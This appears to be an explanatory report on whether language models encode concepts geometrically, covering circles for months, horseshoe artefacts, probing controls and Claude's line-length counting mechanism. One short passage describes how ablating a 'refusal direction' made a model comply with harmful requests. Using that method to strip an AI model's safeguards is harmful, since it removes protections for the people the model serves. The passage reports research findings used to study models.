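# Whether Language Models Encode Planning, Uncertainty and Context Geometrically

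## What does it mean to encode something geometrically?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, the model performs a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Anything it retains about the text, such as the subject of the current sentence or the name of a character from ten pages earlier, must be in those lists.

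A list of numbers is also a position in space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Research into the geometry of language models studies where a model's lists of numbers fall in this space and what shapes they form together. This report examines the hypothesis that models depend on such shapes to plan ahead, track uncertainty and retain context. The research is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains what a model does by its internal computations.

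### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings information from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at "it" can draw on the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons.

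Neither part replaces the vector that it receives; each adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the vector after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector once attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call the vector that a network holds at one layer and one token position an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta on which researchers have run many experiments of this sort, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A ten-token sentence therefore leaves behind 320 activations, each of them a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distance and angle have the same formulas there as on paper. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation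 into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

### Concepts as directions

The simplest account of how concepts occupy this space is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept is a direction, a fixed line in activation space, and that the concept's strength is the distance an activation reaches along that line. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an illustration: if an activation extends far along the furriness direction, the model at that layer represents its input as strongly furry. To measure the extent, one multiplies the activation and the direction number by number and sums the products. In its strong form the hypothesis covers every concept, so that an activation h is roughly a weighted sum,

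h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which each φ is a direction and each α the strength of its concept in the text at hand. A weaker form claims this for some concepts only. Directions for geographical location, historical date and the truth of a statement are among the findings that *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews, and they support the weaker form. Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings.

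Researchers look for directions rather than only examining individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model that uses these nearly perpendicular directions can store far more concepts than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them, and each neuron then takes part in many concepts. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons responded to several concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

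### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a quantity from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents grammatical tense, for example, researchers collect activations from several thousand sentences, label each as past or present, fit the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy can mislead, because the probe may have memorised which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a common safeguard, the control task, which gives each word a random label. If a probe learns the random labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy is little evidence that the model represents tense.

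Probes only read activations, while activation patching changes them by replacing an activation in one run with that from another. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", save the activation at "Italy" in some layer, and put it in place of the activation at "France". If the model now answers "Rome" to the France prompt, that activation carried information about the country. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that results depend on the choice of prompts, the size of the piece exchanged and the measure of success.

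Ablation removes a component, direction or feature from the activations to see what fails, while steering adds to an activation, or moves it, to change what the model does. The same vector can be used for both. Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and deleting it made the model comply with harmful ones. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the two operations rest on different assumptions, since the vector's length affects the result of adding it but not of deleting it. The success of both operations also doesn't show that the model has no other representation of refusal.

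All these methods need a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds candidates without one. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, known as features, from a learned set that is usually several times larger than the number of dimensions. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the reconstructed activation, z the list of feature strengths and λ a constant. The left-hand term grows with the error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term grows with the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero. A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation: it takes in what an MLP layer takes in and imitates what the layer puts out, again through a few active features, so that researchers can trace the influence of one feature on another. Both tools build the linear hypothesis into their design. Goodfire, an interpretability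 company, objects that they treat every concept as a single straight line.

### Circles for days and months

Days of the week illustrate the objection, because they repeat in a cycle and a straight line never loops back. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open models, place the days in order around one circle and the months around another. They used sparse autoencoders to find features and grouped them by the angles between them, since features that jointly describe a curve should point in similar directions. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape these formed. Two numerical tests screened for groups that no rotation could split into separate, simpler parts, as a location splits into latitude and longitude. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2,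 the days ranked ninth and the months twenty-eighth.

Shapes like these are manifolds, smooth curves or surfaces on which the values of one quantity lie. The broader geometric claim is that some concepts occupy manifolds that no single direction can capture. The circles probably get their shape from the statistics of the training text, but this doesn't tell us whether the model uses them.

Engels and colleagues tested this with problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10 even though it also has the circles, so having them is not enough to solve the problems. In the two larger models, the researchers took the activation at the day or month, moved it to another value's place on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers,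 this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

### Halfway between January and July

When values lie along a curve, the straight-line midpoint between two of them may not represent any value. Suppose the twelve months are spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). The midpoint between January and July is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is equally far from all twelve months and represents none of them. If the months were evenly spaced along a straight line instead, that midpoint would be April.

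The midpoint between January and April is (0.5, 0.5). It is √0.5, or about 0.71, from the centre, so it is also off the circle, but its direction is correct, between February and March. The midpoint of any two months lies at a radius equal to the cosine of half the angle between them. For neighbours such as January and February the radius is 0.97, so a straight line works nearly as well as the curve, but the error grows as the months get further apart.

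A single direction is also not enough to tell the months apart. December and February are both at 0.87 on the horizontal axis and differ only on the vertical axis, where December is at −0.5 and February is at 0.5.

Something similar happens in real activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of moving Llama-3.1-8B's activations from one day of the week to a distant one. Moving them in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, while a path along the fitted curve passed through the days in order.

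A point halfway between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for this in the same model with prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." At even odds the activations lay 21 to 27% closer to the centre, but they had moved inwards along the spoke of one day or the other, leaving the space between the days largely empty. Positions between the days did not encode time of day either. Pushing an activation along the ring, halfway to the next day, changed the model's predicted time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A smooth curve through seven points is partly the researcher's interpolation, so any claim about what lies between the points needs separate evidence.

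Whether a circle refutes the linear hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that earlier statements of the hypothesis had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale as vectors do. Olah considered the second more fundamental, and a circle can satisfy it. The model can add a point on the circle to the rest of the activation, and a more intense "Tuesday" lies farther from the centre in the same direction. Engels and colleagues saw something similar. Distance from the centre tracked intensity, which makes the full shape closer to a cone. They call their circles linear because they lie in a flat subspace, but also non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

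Yao and colleagues group several hypotheses under one name. A concept may be a constant displacement between activations, a set of weights for reading out a quantity, a term in a sum, or a subspace of several dimensions. These are not interchangeable. If we rescale an axis so that every activation doubles along it, a displacement along that axis also doubles, but a probe's weight on that axis must halve to give the same reading. The vector used to read a concept and the vector used to steer it are therefore different kinds of object, even when both have 4,096 entries.

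### Decodable, structured, used

Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) presents the strong version of the geometric view. Its opening essay, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, argues that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks", and that nobody can fully understand a network's computations without them, just as nobody could work out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. The essay uses "linear" only for concepts represented as one direction with one magnitude, though it acknowledges that some definitions allow curves.

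The claim that a model encodes something geometrically is trivially true without further conditions, because every activation is a point and any set of points has some shape. A claim about geometry has content only if an experiment could show it to be false, and three tests make that possible. A quantity is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. It is structured if its layout matches the quantity's own structure, so that months form a cycle and ages a sequence. It is used if changing its representation changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

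Being able to decode a property from a model's activations does not guarantee that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on which bracket is still open. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream, but ablating the directions they found did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention from each closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. The result depends on where the intervention is made, though, since interventions inside the attention calculation showed that the decoded directions do play some part in guiding attention.

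The gap also appears in larger models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, a linear readout could often recover the broader category a word belongs to, but the same directions only weakly controlled the model's predictions. A model can also use information that is hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, patching certain middle-layer activations flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from them.

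A model can encode a geometric structure without using it for the calculation it seems suited to. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) confirmed that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle at the token that names the month. But to find the month six months after August, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14, using numbers represented on separate circles, and converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the month circle. The addition happens at layer 18, and a month circle doesn't appear at the answer position until layers 22 to 25. Patching activations from "6 + 8 =" into a month problem tended to produce February, and patching in the other direction tended to produce 14.

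This result is compatible with the earlier interventions by Engels and colleagues. Moving an activation from "Monday" to "Friday" and getting Friday's answer shows that the model uses that plane to determine the day, but the experiment would work just as well if the seven days were arranged on the plane in scrambled order. To show that the shape matters, an experiment has to find a change in behaviour that follows from the shape and can't be explained by anything simpler.

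As an example of planning, suppose a model has just ended a line of verse with "light". The coming rhyme is decodable if a probe can read "night" from the activations before the model starts the next line. It is structured if candidate words that sound alike lie close together in the activation space. It is used if replacing "night" with "sight" in the activations makes the new line end in "sight", which is forward planning. Backward planning also requires the earlier words in the line to change so that they lead to the new ending.

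Uncertainty has a mathematical form that a model's activations can be compared against. Suppose a text records draws from one of three urns, and the model has to infer which. The belief state, meaning the probability of each urn given the draws so far, is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one urn. If the model encodes this belief state geometrically, a probe should recover the three probabilities, and the recovered points should keep the proportions of the triangle, with an even split in the middle. Shifting an activation towards one corner should change the model's prediction for the next draw by the amount that the shifted probabilities imply.

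Context is more mixed, because only some of it has an order. The number of characters since the last line break is ordered, so researchers can check that the activation for 41 lies near the one for 42 and far from the one for 80, and that moving an activation from 41 to 80 changes when the model starts a new line. Other context consists of unordered facts, such as Anna having the key and Ben having the map. A probe can read off who has what, and patching can swap the owners, but the test of structure can check much less, because no arrangement of Anna and Ben represents these facts more faithfully than another.

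## Why do curved shapes appear, and when is a curve evidence?

GPT-2 arranges the months in a circle but can barely do arithmetic with them, so arithmetic is probably not the reason for the circle. The circle more likely comes from the training text. People mention January with December and February more often than with August, and a model that compresses such patterns into a limited number of dimensions will tend to place neighbouring months close together.

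Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turned this idea into a proof for word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector. Training aligns the vectors of words that occur near each other. Given enough dimensions and some simplifying assumptions, the dot product of two words' vectors (multiply them number by number and sum) ends up equal to

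M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j close together in the text, and P_i and P_j are the frequencies of each word on its own. M is zero for two words that meet only as often as chance would bring them together, and 2/3 for words that meet twice as often. The key assumption is that M depends only on the gap between two months, so January and March are as similar as June and August. English Wikipedia fits this well, with similarity falling roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

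### Deriving the circle

A small example with invented numbers shows why this produces a circle. Let the similarity of two months be 1 for a month with itself, 0.8 for neighbours, 0.5 at two months apart, 0.2 at three, and 0 at four, five or six. In a 12-by-12 table of these similarities, the row for January is

1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8

and the row for February is the same list shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A table built this way is a circulant matrix.

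Researchers usually plot such a table using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. When the similarities are dot products, this amounts to finding the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that multiplying by the table only scales, with every number changing by the same factor. That factor is the eigenvalue, and it measures how much of the variation lies along the corresponding direction.

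For a circulant matrix, the eigenvectors are waves. Number the months j = 0 to 11 and give each the value cos(30°j), which makes one full wave over the year. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with a weighted sum over the months around it. These come in pairs, one d months earlier and one d months later, and

cos(30°(j − d)) + cos(30°(j + d)) = 2 cos(30°d) cos(30°j)

so every pair contributes a multiple of the month's own value. The total is

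(1 + 2 × 0.8 cos 30° + 2 × 0.5 cos 60° + 2 × 0.2 cos 90°) cos(30°j) = 2.89 cos(30°j)

The multiplication only scales the list, by a factor of 2.89. It scales the sine wave by the same factor. If we plot the cosine on one axis and the sine on the other, month j lands at an angle of 30j degrees, and the twelve months form a circle in calendar order.

Faster waves are eigenvectors too, but they carry less of the variance:

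| Waves per year | Components | Eigenvalue of each | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | none (PCA subtracts the mean) |
| 1 | 2 | 2.89 | 72% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 22.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.11 | 3% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The eigenvalues add up to 12. Removing the mean leaves 8, and the first pair accounts for 5.77 of that. The twice-yearly pair is also substantial, and it bends the circle out of its plane. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, replotted the weekday and month circles of Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found such a bend, which was not visible in the original flat plots.

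### How far the explanation reaches

The proof covers only word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues also compared its predictions with activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and found the same loop for months. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the components better than their absolute scale. It also doesn't account for context, which matters for a word like "May". Gemma's activation for "May" lies off the loop when the word appears alone, presumably because of its other meaning, and the distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

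When the researchers reset the co-occurrence of every pair of months in their Wikipedia statistics to chance level, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle, in the right order. This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" tends to appear with December and "beach" with August, so the other words that appear with each month can determine its position. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

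Whether a model arranges the months in a circle depends on how tightly it has to compress the text, as well as on the text itself. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each chunk of Wikipedia text. They used these records to train an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. PCA on the raw month records gave a circle, and the autoencoder's month vectors formed one too. Overlap between the vectors of related words helps the autoencoder reconstruct its input, since the presence of "December" is some evidence for "Christmas". When the researchers widened the narrow layer, the month vectors became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared, although the first ten Roman numerals were still in order at that width.

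### Why a sequence of years bends

A sequence of years has two ends, so it can't close into a circle, but it can still bend. Suppose seven consecutive years have the same similarities as January to July. If every vector has length 1, the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2 × similarity). This is 0.63 for neighbouring years, 1.00 at two steps, 1.26 at three and 1.41 at four or more. On a straight line, years four steps apart would be 2.53 apart. They are only 1.41 apart, so the line has to bend.

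PCA splits the bent line into waves again. The first component rises from one end of the sequence to the other, while the second has a single hump in the middle. Plotting one against the other gives an arc. Later components add faster waves, which appear as ripples in a three-dimensional plot. Karkada and colleagues derived these curves for exponentially falling similarity and matched them to word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020. The real curves have kinks around the two world wars, where the large number of articles disturbs the regular pattern. Gemma's years have another irregularity, which comes from spelling rather than history. The model processes years one digit at a time and has similar activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935.

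### The horseshoe objection

Statisticians knew this arc long before anyone looked for it in language models. They call it the horseshoe, and it appears in archaeology, ecology and psychology when data have a hidden order. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) used multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA, to map 401 members of the United States House of Representatives by how they voted in 669 votes from 2005. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

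To explain the shape, they assumed that the members of a party are evenly spaced on a left-right line and that similarity falls exponentially with distance. If x runs from 0 at one end of the line to 1 at the other, the two leading components are approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)). Again, the first goes from low to high and the second has a single hump. Karkada and colleagues apply the same exponential rule to the similarity between years. The arc of years in a word embedding and the arc of politicians in House of Representatives voting records therefore have the same mathematical explanation, and such an arc does not by itself show that a model computes with it.

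A curve can appear even when the data have no meaningful order. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) applied PCA to 1,000 random steps in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Each component of the path was a clean cosine wave, and the first two together traced a smooth arc. The arc requires only that each point lie near the one before it. Neuroscientists face the same problem, because most brain signals change gradually. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that PCA extracts oscillating components from almost any smooth signal, and that very different datasets can produce the same ones.

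Microbiologists disagree about whether the horseshoe is only an artefact. The review *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* attributes it to measures of dissimilarity that reach their maximum once two samples have nothing in common, much as the distance between years stops growing at 1.41. Morton, Toran and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses*, argue that horseshoes can reveal which microbes live in which environments. Both can be right, because the order of the points along the arc may follow something real, such as soil acidity, while the bend comes from the measure reaching its maximum. Similarly, in a language model, a curve with the years in the right order shows that the activations preserve the order of time, which counts towards the test of structure, but it isn't evidence that the model computes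 with the curve.

### Curves that a task requires

An inherited curve could still be useful. Modell and colleagues point out that network layers process activations largely through weighted sums, and that these sums can express more when the activations lie on a bent curve. If the years from 1900 to 1999 lay on a straight line, a weighted sum could only rise or fall steadily across them, so it couldn't pick out the 1950s by peaking in the middle. The second component of a horseshoe does peak there. Modell and colleagues argue that this would be an advantage, but they didn't test whether a model uses it.

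Along the curve in GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Measuring time as the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released the model, gave a correlation of 0.99 between distance in time and distance along the curve. This scale was tried after even spacing had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The logarithmic scale also fits poorly with the assumption that only the gap between two years matters, although the two studies used different models.

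Some shapes can't come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. They used the 1,000 largest cities and showed each pair only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to get the answer. When the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22.4%, about the same as guessing among four quadrants. In a network trained to add numbers on a clock face, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.0% and 3.1% in the same two tests. A count of the characters in a line of text might arise for a similar reason, since a model needs it to place line breaks.

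### Controls

Several controls help to tell these cases apart. The easiest is to fit a curve or probe on some values and test it on others. Karkada and colleagues fitted a probe to 60 of the years between 1900 and 2020 and predicted the rest. Once the probe used as many components as there were training years, it fitted those years almost perfectly, but its errors on the others rose sharply. In the city experiment, a probe fitted to some of the cities explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of the held-out ones. Success on held-out values shows that the researcher hasn't drawn a flexible curve through noise, but horseshoes also pass this test, because in any smooth sequence the missing points lie between their neighbours.

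Random baselines address that weakness if they suit the question. Random labels, as in the control task for probes, don't change the arc in a PCA plot because PCA doesn't use labels. A random walk is a better comparison for the arc. *The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory. One can also run the same analysis on the raw text statistics, as Prieto and colleagues did with the months. If the curve in the model looks the same as the curve in the data, the model may only have copied it.

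Another baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Any curve found there comes from the input or the architecture, not from training. The similarity between Gemma's activations for 1735 and 1835 might well appear in an untrained network too, because the two years share three of their four digits.

Showing that the model uses the curve requires an intervention, which none of these comparisons includes. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley, and found that the activations for the car's different positions lay along a winding curve. Moving an activation along the curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly over the hills. Moving it in a straight line garbled the image, or made the car jump to another position where the line crossed the curve.

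So the network does use position along the string, but it may not use the bends. Two images of a small car in distant places share no car pixels, so their similarity stops falling with distance, as it does for distant years, and this may be why the string is curved. During training, the later layers received only activations on or near the string, so they could fail elsewhere whatever the reason for its shape. Moving activations the same distance in random directions would show how much of the damage comes just from leaving the region covered in training. It would be even more informative if the distance moved along the curve predicted how much the output changed.

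A shape would be the most convincing evidence if theory predicted it before anyone examined the activations, and if smoothly falling similarity wouldn't produce it by itself. Theory predicts such shapes for belief states, because the process that generates a text determines where each belief state should lie.

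## How does a model keep track of its place in a line of text?

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as emails, source code and court rulings, is wrapped at a fixed width. To predict these line breaks, a model must count the characters in the current line. Its input does not include this count, only tokens, which vary in length and are not labeled with their length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, keeps this count and uses it, from its first layer to its prediction of a line break.

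In one prompt, the lines wrap at 50 characters. The current line is 42 characters long and ends in "called", and the most likely next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, that word would add 10 characters and bring the line to 52, so the correct prediction is a newline. To get this right, the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and allow for the length of a word it hasn't produced yet. The researchers also rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

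### Adding up the tokens

The counting happens mostly in attention layers, each of which has many heads that work in parallel. At each token position, a head computes a vector called a query and takes its dot product with a vector called a key at every earlier position. The larger the dot product, the more the head attends to that earlier position, meaning it copies more information from there.

The vector that the model looks up for each token already reflects the token's length, and five heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a rough count of the characters in the line so far. Each head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which its output favours counts between 5 and 20. Once the newline is too far back for the head to attend to, its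 output favours a count of 40, because the line must then be about eight tokens long, at roughly five characters per token. The head lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

The other heads switch attention from the newline to the recent tokens at different points in the line, so together they cover its whole length. The summed output of the five heads explains 93% of the variation in the true count. Including the second-layer heads that refine the estimate brings the total to eleven heads and the variation explained to 97%.

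### The counting curve

A linear probe can read the character count from the residual stream, explaining 98.5% of its variation, even though the counts lie along a curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance, and within them the counts followed a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three. The count is also approximate, and probes trained to identify the exact number were off by about 5 characters on average.

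The researchers first noticed the curve through ten sparse features that respond to position in the line. They found these features with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns features across several layers. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so usually two are active at once, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. In this way the features resemble place cells, neurons in a rodent's brain that fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature.

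### Why the curve ripples

The curve is a compromise between two other ways to represent the 150 counts. A model could give each count its own perpendicular direction, but this would use 150 dimensions. It could also put all the counts on one straight line, but neighbouring counts would then be very close together unless the line were extremely long. Very long vectors cause problems in a transformer, which repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard size.

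The advantage is easy to calculate in a simplified version where the counts form a closed loop. Suppose every point must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre. The 150 counts could lie on a line from −1 to 1, or on a circle with 2.4 degrees between neighbours. A third option adds waves that go round two and three times as fast. With θ = 2.4° × j, count j then sits at

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3

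| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Circle with two faster waves | 6 | 0.090 |

The faster waves make the curve ripple, which fits more length into the same space and puts neighbouring counts more than twice as far apart as on the plain circle. But they also make some distant counts more alike than they should be. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On the six-dimensional curve, it falls from 0.63 for counts 10 apart to −0.44 for counts 30 apart, then rises to 0 for counts 50 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound in Claude's activations and call it ringing, after a similar effect in signal processing.

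The researchers also produced ripples in a simulation with no language model. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. This supports the idea that the shape is an efficient way to pack many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. It also means we can't infer from the ripples alone what the model does with the curve, just as we can't from the bend in a sequence of years.

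### Detecting the edge of the line

To calculate how much space is left, the model has to compare the current count with the line width, which it stores at the newline tokens on a second curve of the same kind. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count of 50 and a width of 50 are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25. But certain attention heads, called boundary heads, rotate one curve against the other as they compute their queries and keys. After this rotation, each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

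The simplified curve shows why a rotation is useful. Suppose a head rotates each count forward by five characters. In a 50-character line, a count of 42 moves to 47, three short of the width, and the similarity between the rotated count and the width is 0.96. A count of 20 moves to 25, and the similarity is −0.33. The head therefore attends to the newline only when the line is close to its full width, and the information it copies from there indicates that the line is nearly full. The same rotation works for every width, so at 72 characters in an 80-character line, the similarity is again 0.96.

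Plain numbers on a straight line couldn't do this, because the dot product would multiply them. A count of 42 would score 2,100 with a width of 50 and 3,360 with a width of 80, so the line with more space left would get the higher score.

The model combines three boundary heads to track how many characters are left in the line, because a single head is not precise enough. One head's output is almost the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The three heads use different rotations, and each is most sensitive over a different range. Their outputs add up to a curve that separates all the values, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted there had to be others, because one head's output is nearly a straight line and could not produce this curve by itself.

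### Will the next word fit?

The last step is to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so we can picture the remaining space on a horizontal axis and the word length on a vertical one. The "aluminum" example has 8 characters left and needs 10, which puts it at (8, 10). If the next word were "tin", it would need 5 characters, including the space and the full stop, and the point would be (8, 5). These points fall on opposite sides of the diagonal where the two numbers are equal. Above the diagonal, the word is too long and the model should start a new line, while below it the word fits.

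If the model added both numbers along the same direction, (8, 10) and (10, 8) would both come to 18, even though the word fits in the second case and not in the first. Keeping the numbers at right angles distinguishes the two cases and allows each number to be read separately.

Gurnee and colleagues computed such a boundary from averaged activations and applied it to real text. It achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning that given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because the model guesses the next word wrong. The sparse features show the same step on the "aluminum" prompt. One feature for saying "aluminum" and another for the approaching edge feed into a third, which raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum".

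This step is the least complete part of the account. The researchers did not work out how the model handles words made of several tokens, or several likely words of different lengths. They compared its predictions at the end of a line with those for the same text without line breaks. The differences were larger than they would be if the model just gave the newline the probability of every word too long to fit.

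### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers ablated the six-dimensional subspace in an early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for a different number. Changing only the six dimensions altered whether the model broke the line. Similar experiments on the two dimensions for the remaining space also worked.

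These interventions show that the model uses the count, but like the experiments on the days of the week, they don't show that the order along the curve matters. The boundary heads are better evidence for that, because no single rotation could move every count forward by five if the counts were scrambled. Even a smooth curve doesn't guarantee that such a rotation exists. Curves made of regular waves can slide along themselves in this way, but the curves in the simulation generally can't. A more direct test would be to change a head's rotation by a known angle and check whether lines break earlier or later by the corresponding number of characters.

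The mechanism also suggested a way to disrupt the model's newline predictions. Some of the counting heads attend from one newline to the previous one, but in git diffs, which list changes to computer code, they also attend to the marker "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines, the heads attended to the marker as well, and the model no longer predicted the newline. The researchers compare this to visual illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

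The researchers tried 180 two-character strings to see whether any odd insertion would have the same effect. Before the insertions, the probability of a newline was 0.79. Most strings lowered it moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly related to code or used as separators. In general, the drop was larger for strings that drew more attention away from the newline. The illusion confirms the heads' role on text that the researchers had not used to find them, but the same insertions could also mislead a model that counted without a curve.

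### The curve in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other groups have looked for the curve in open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where the line should break. They also trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count.

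| Model | Newlines predicted | Variation in count explained by best probe | Best layer | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 87% | 11 | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72% | 6 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85% | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 74% | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 36% | 6 | 78.8% |

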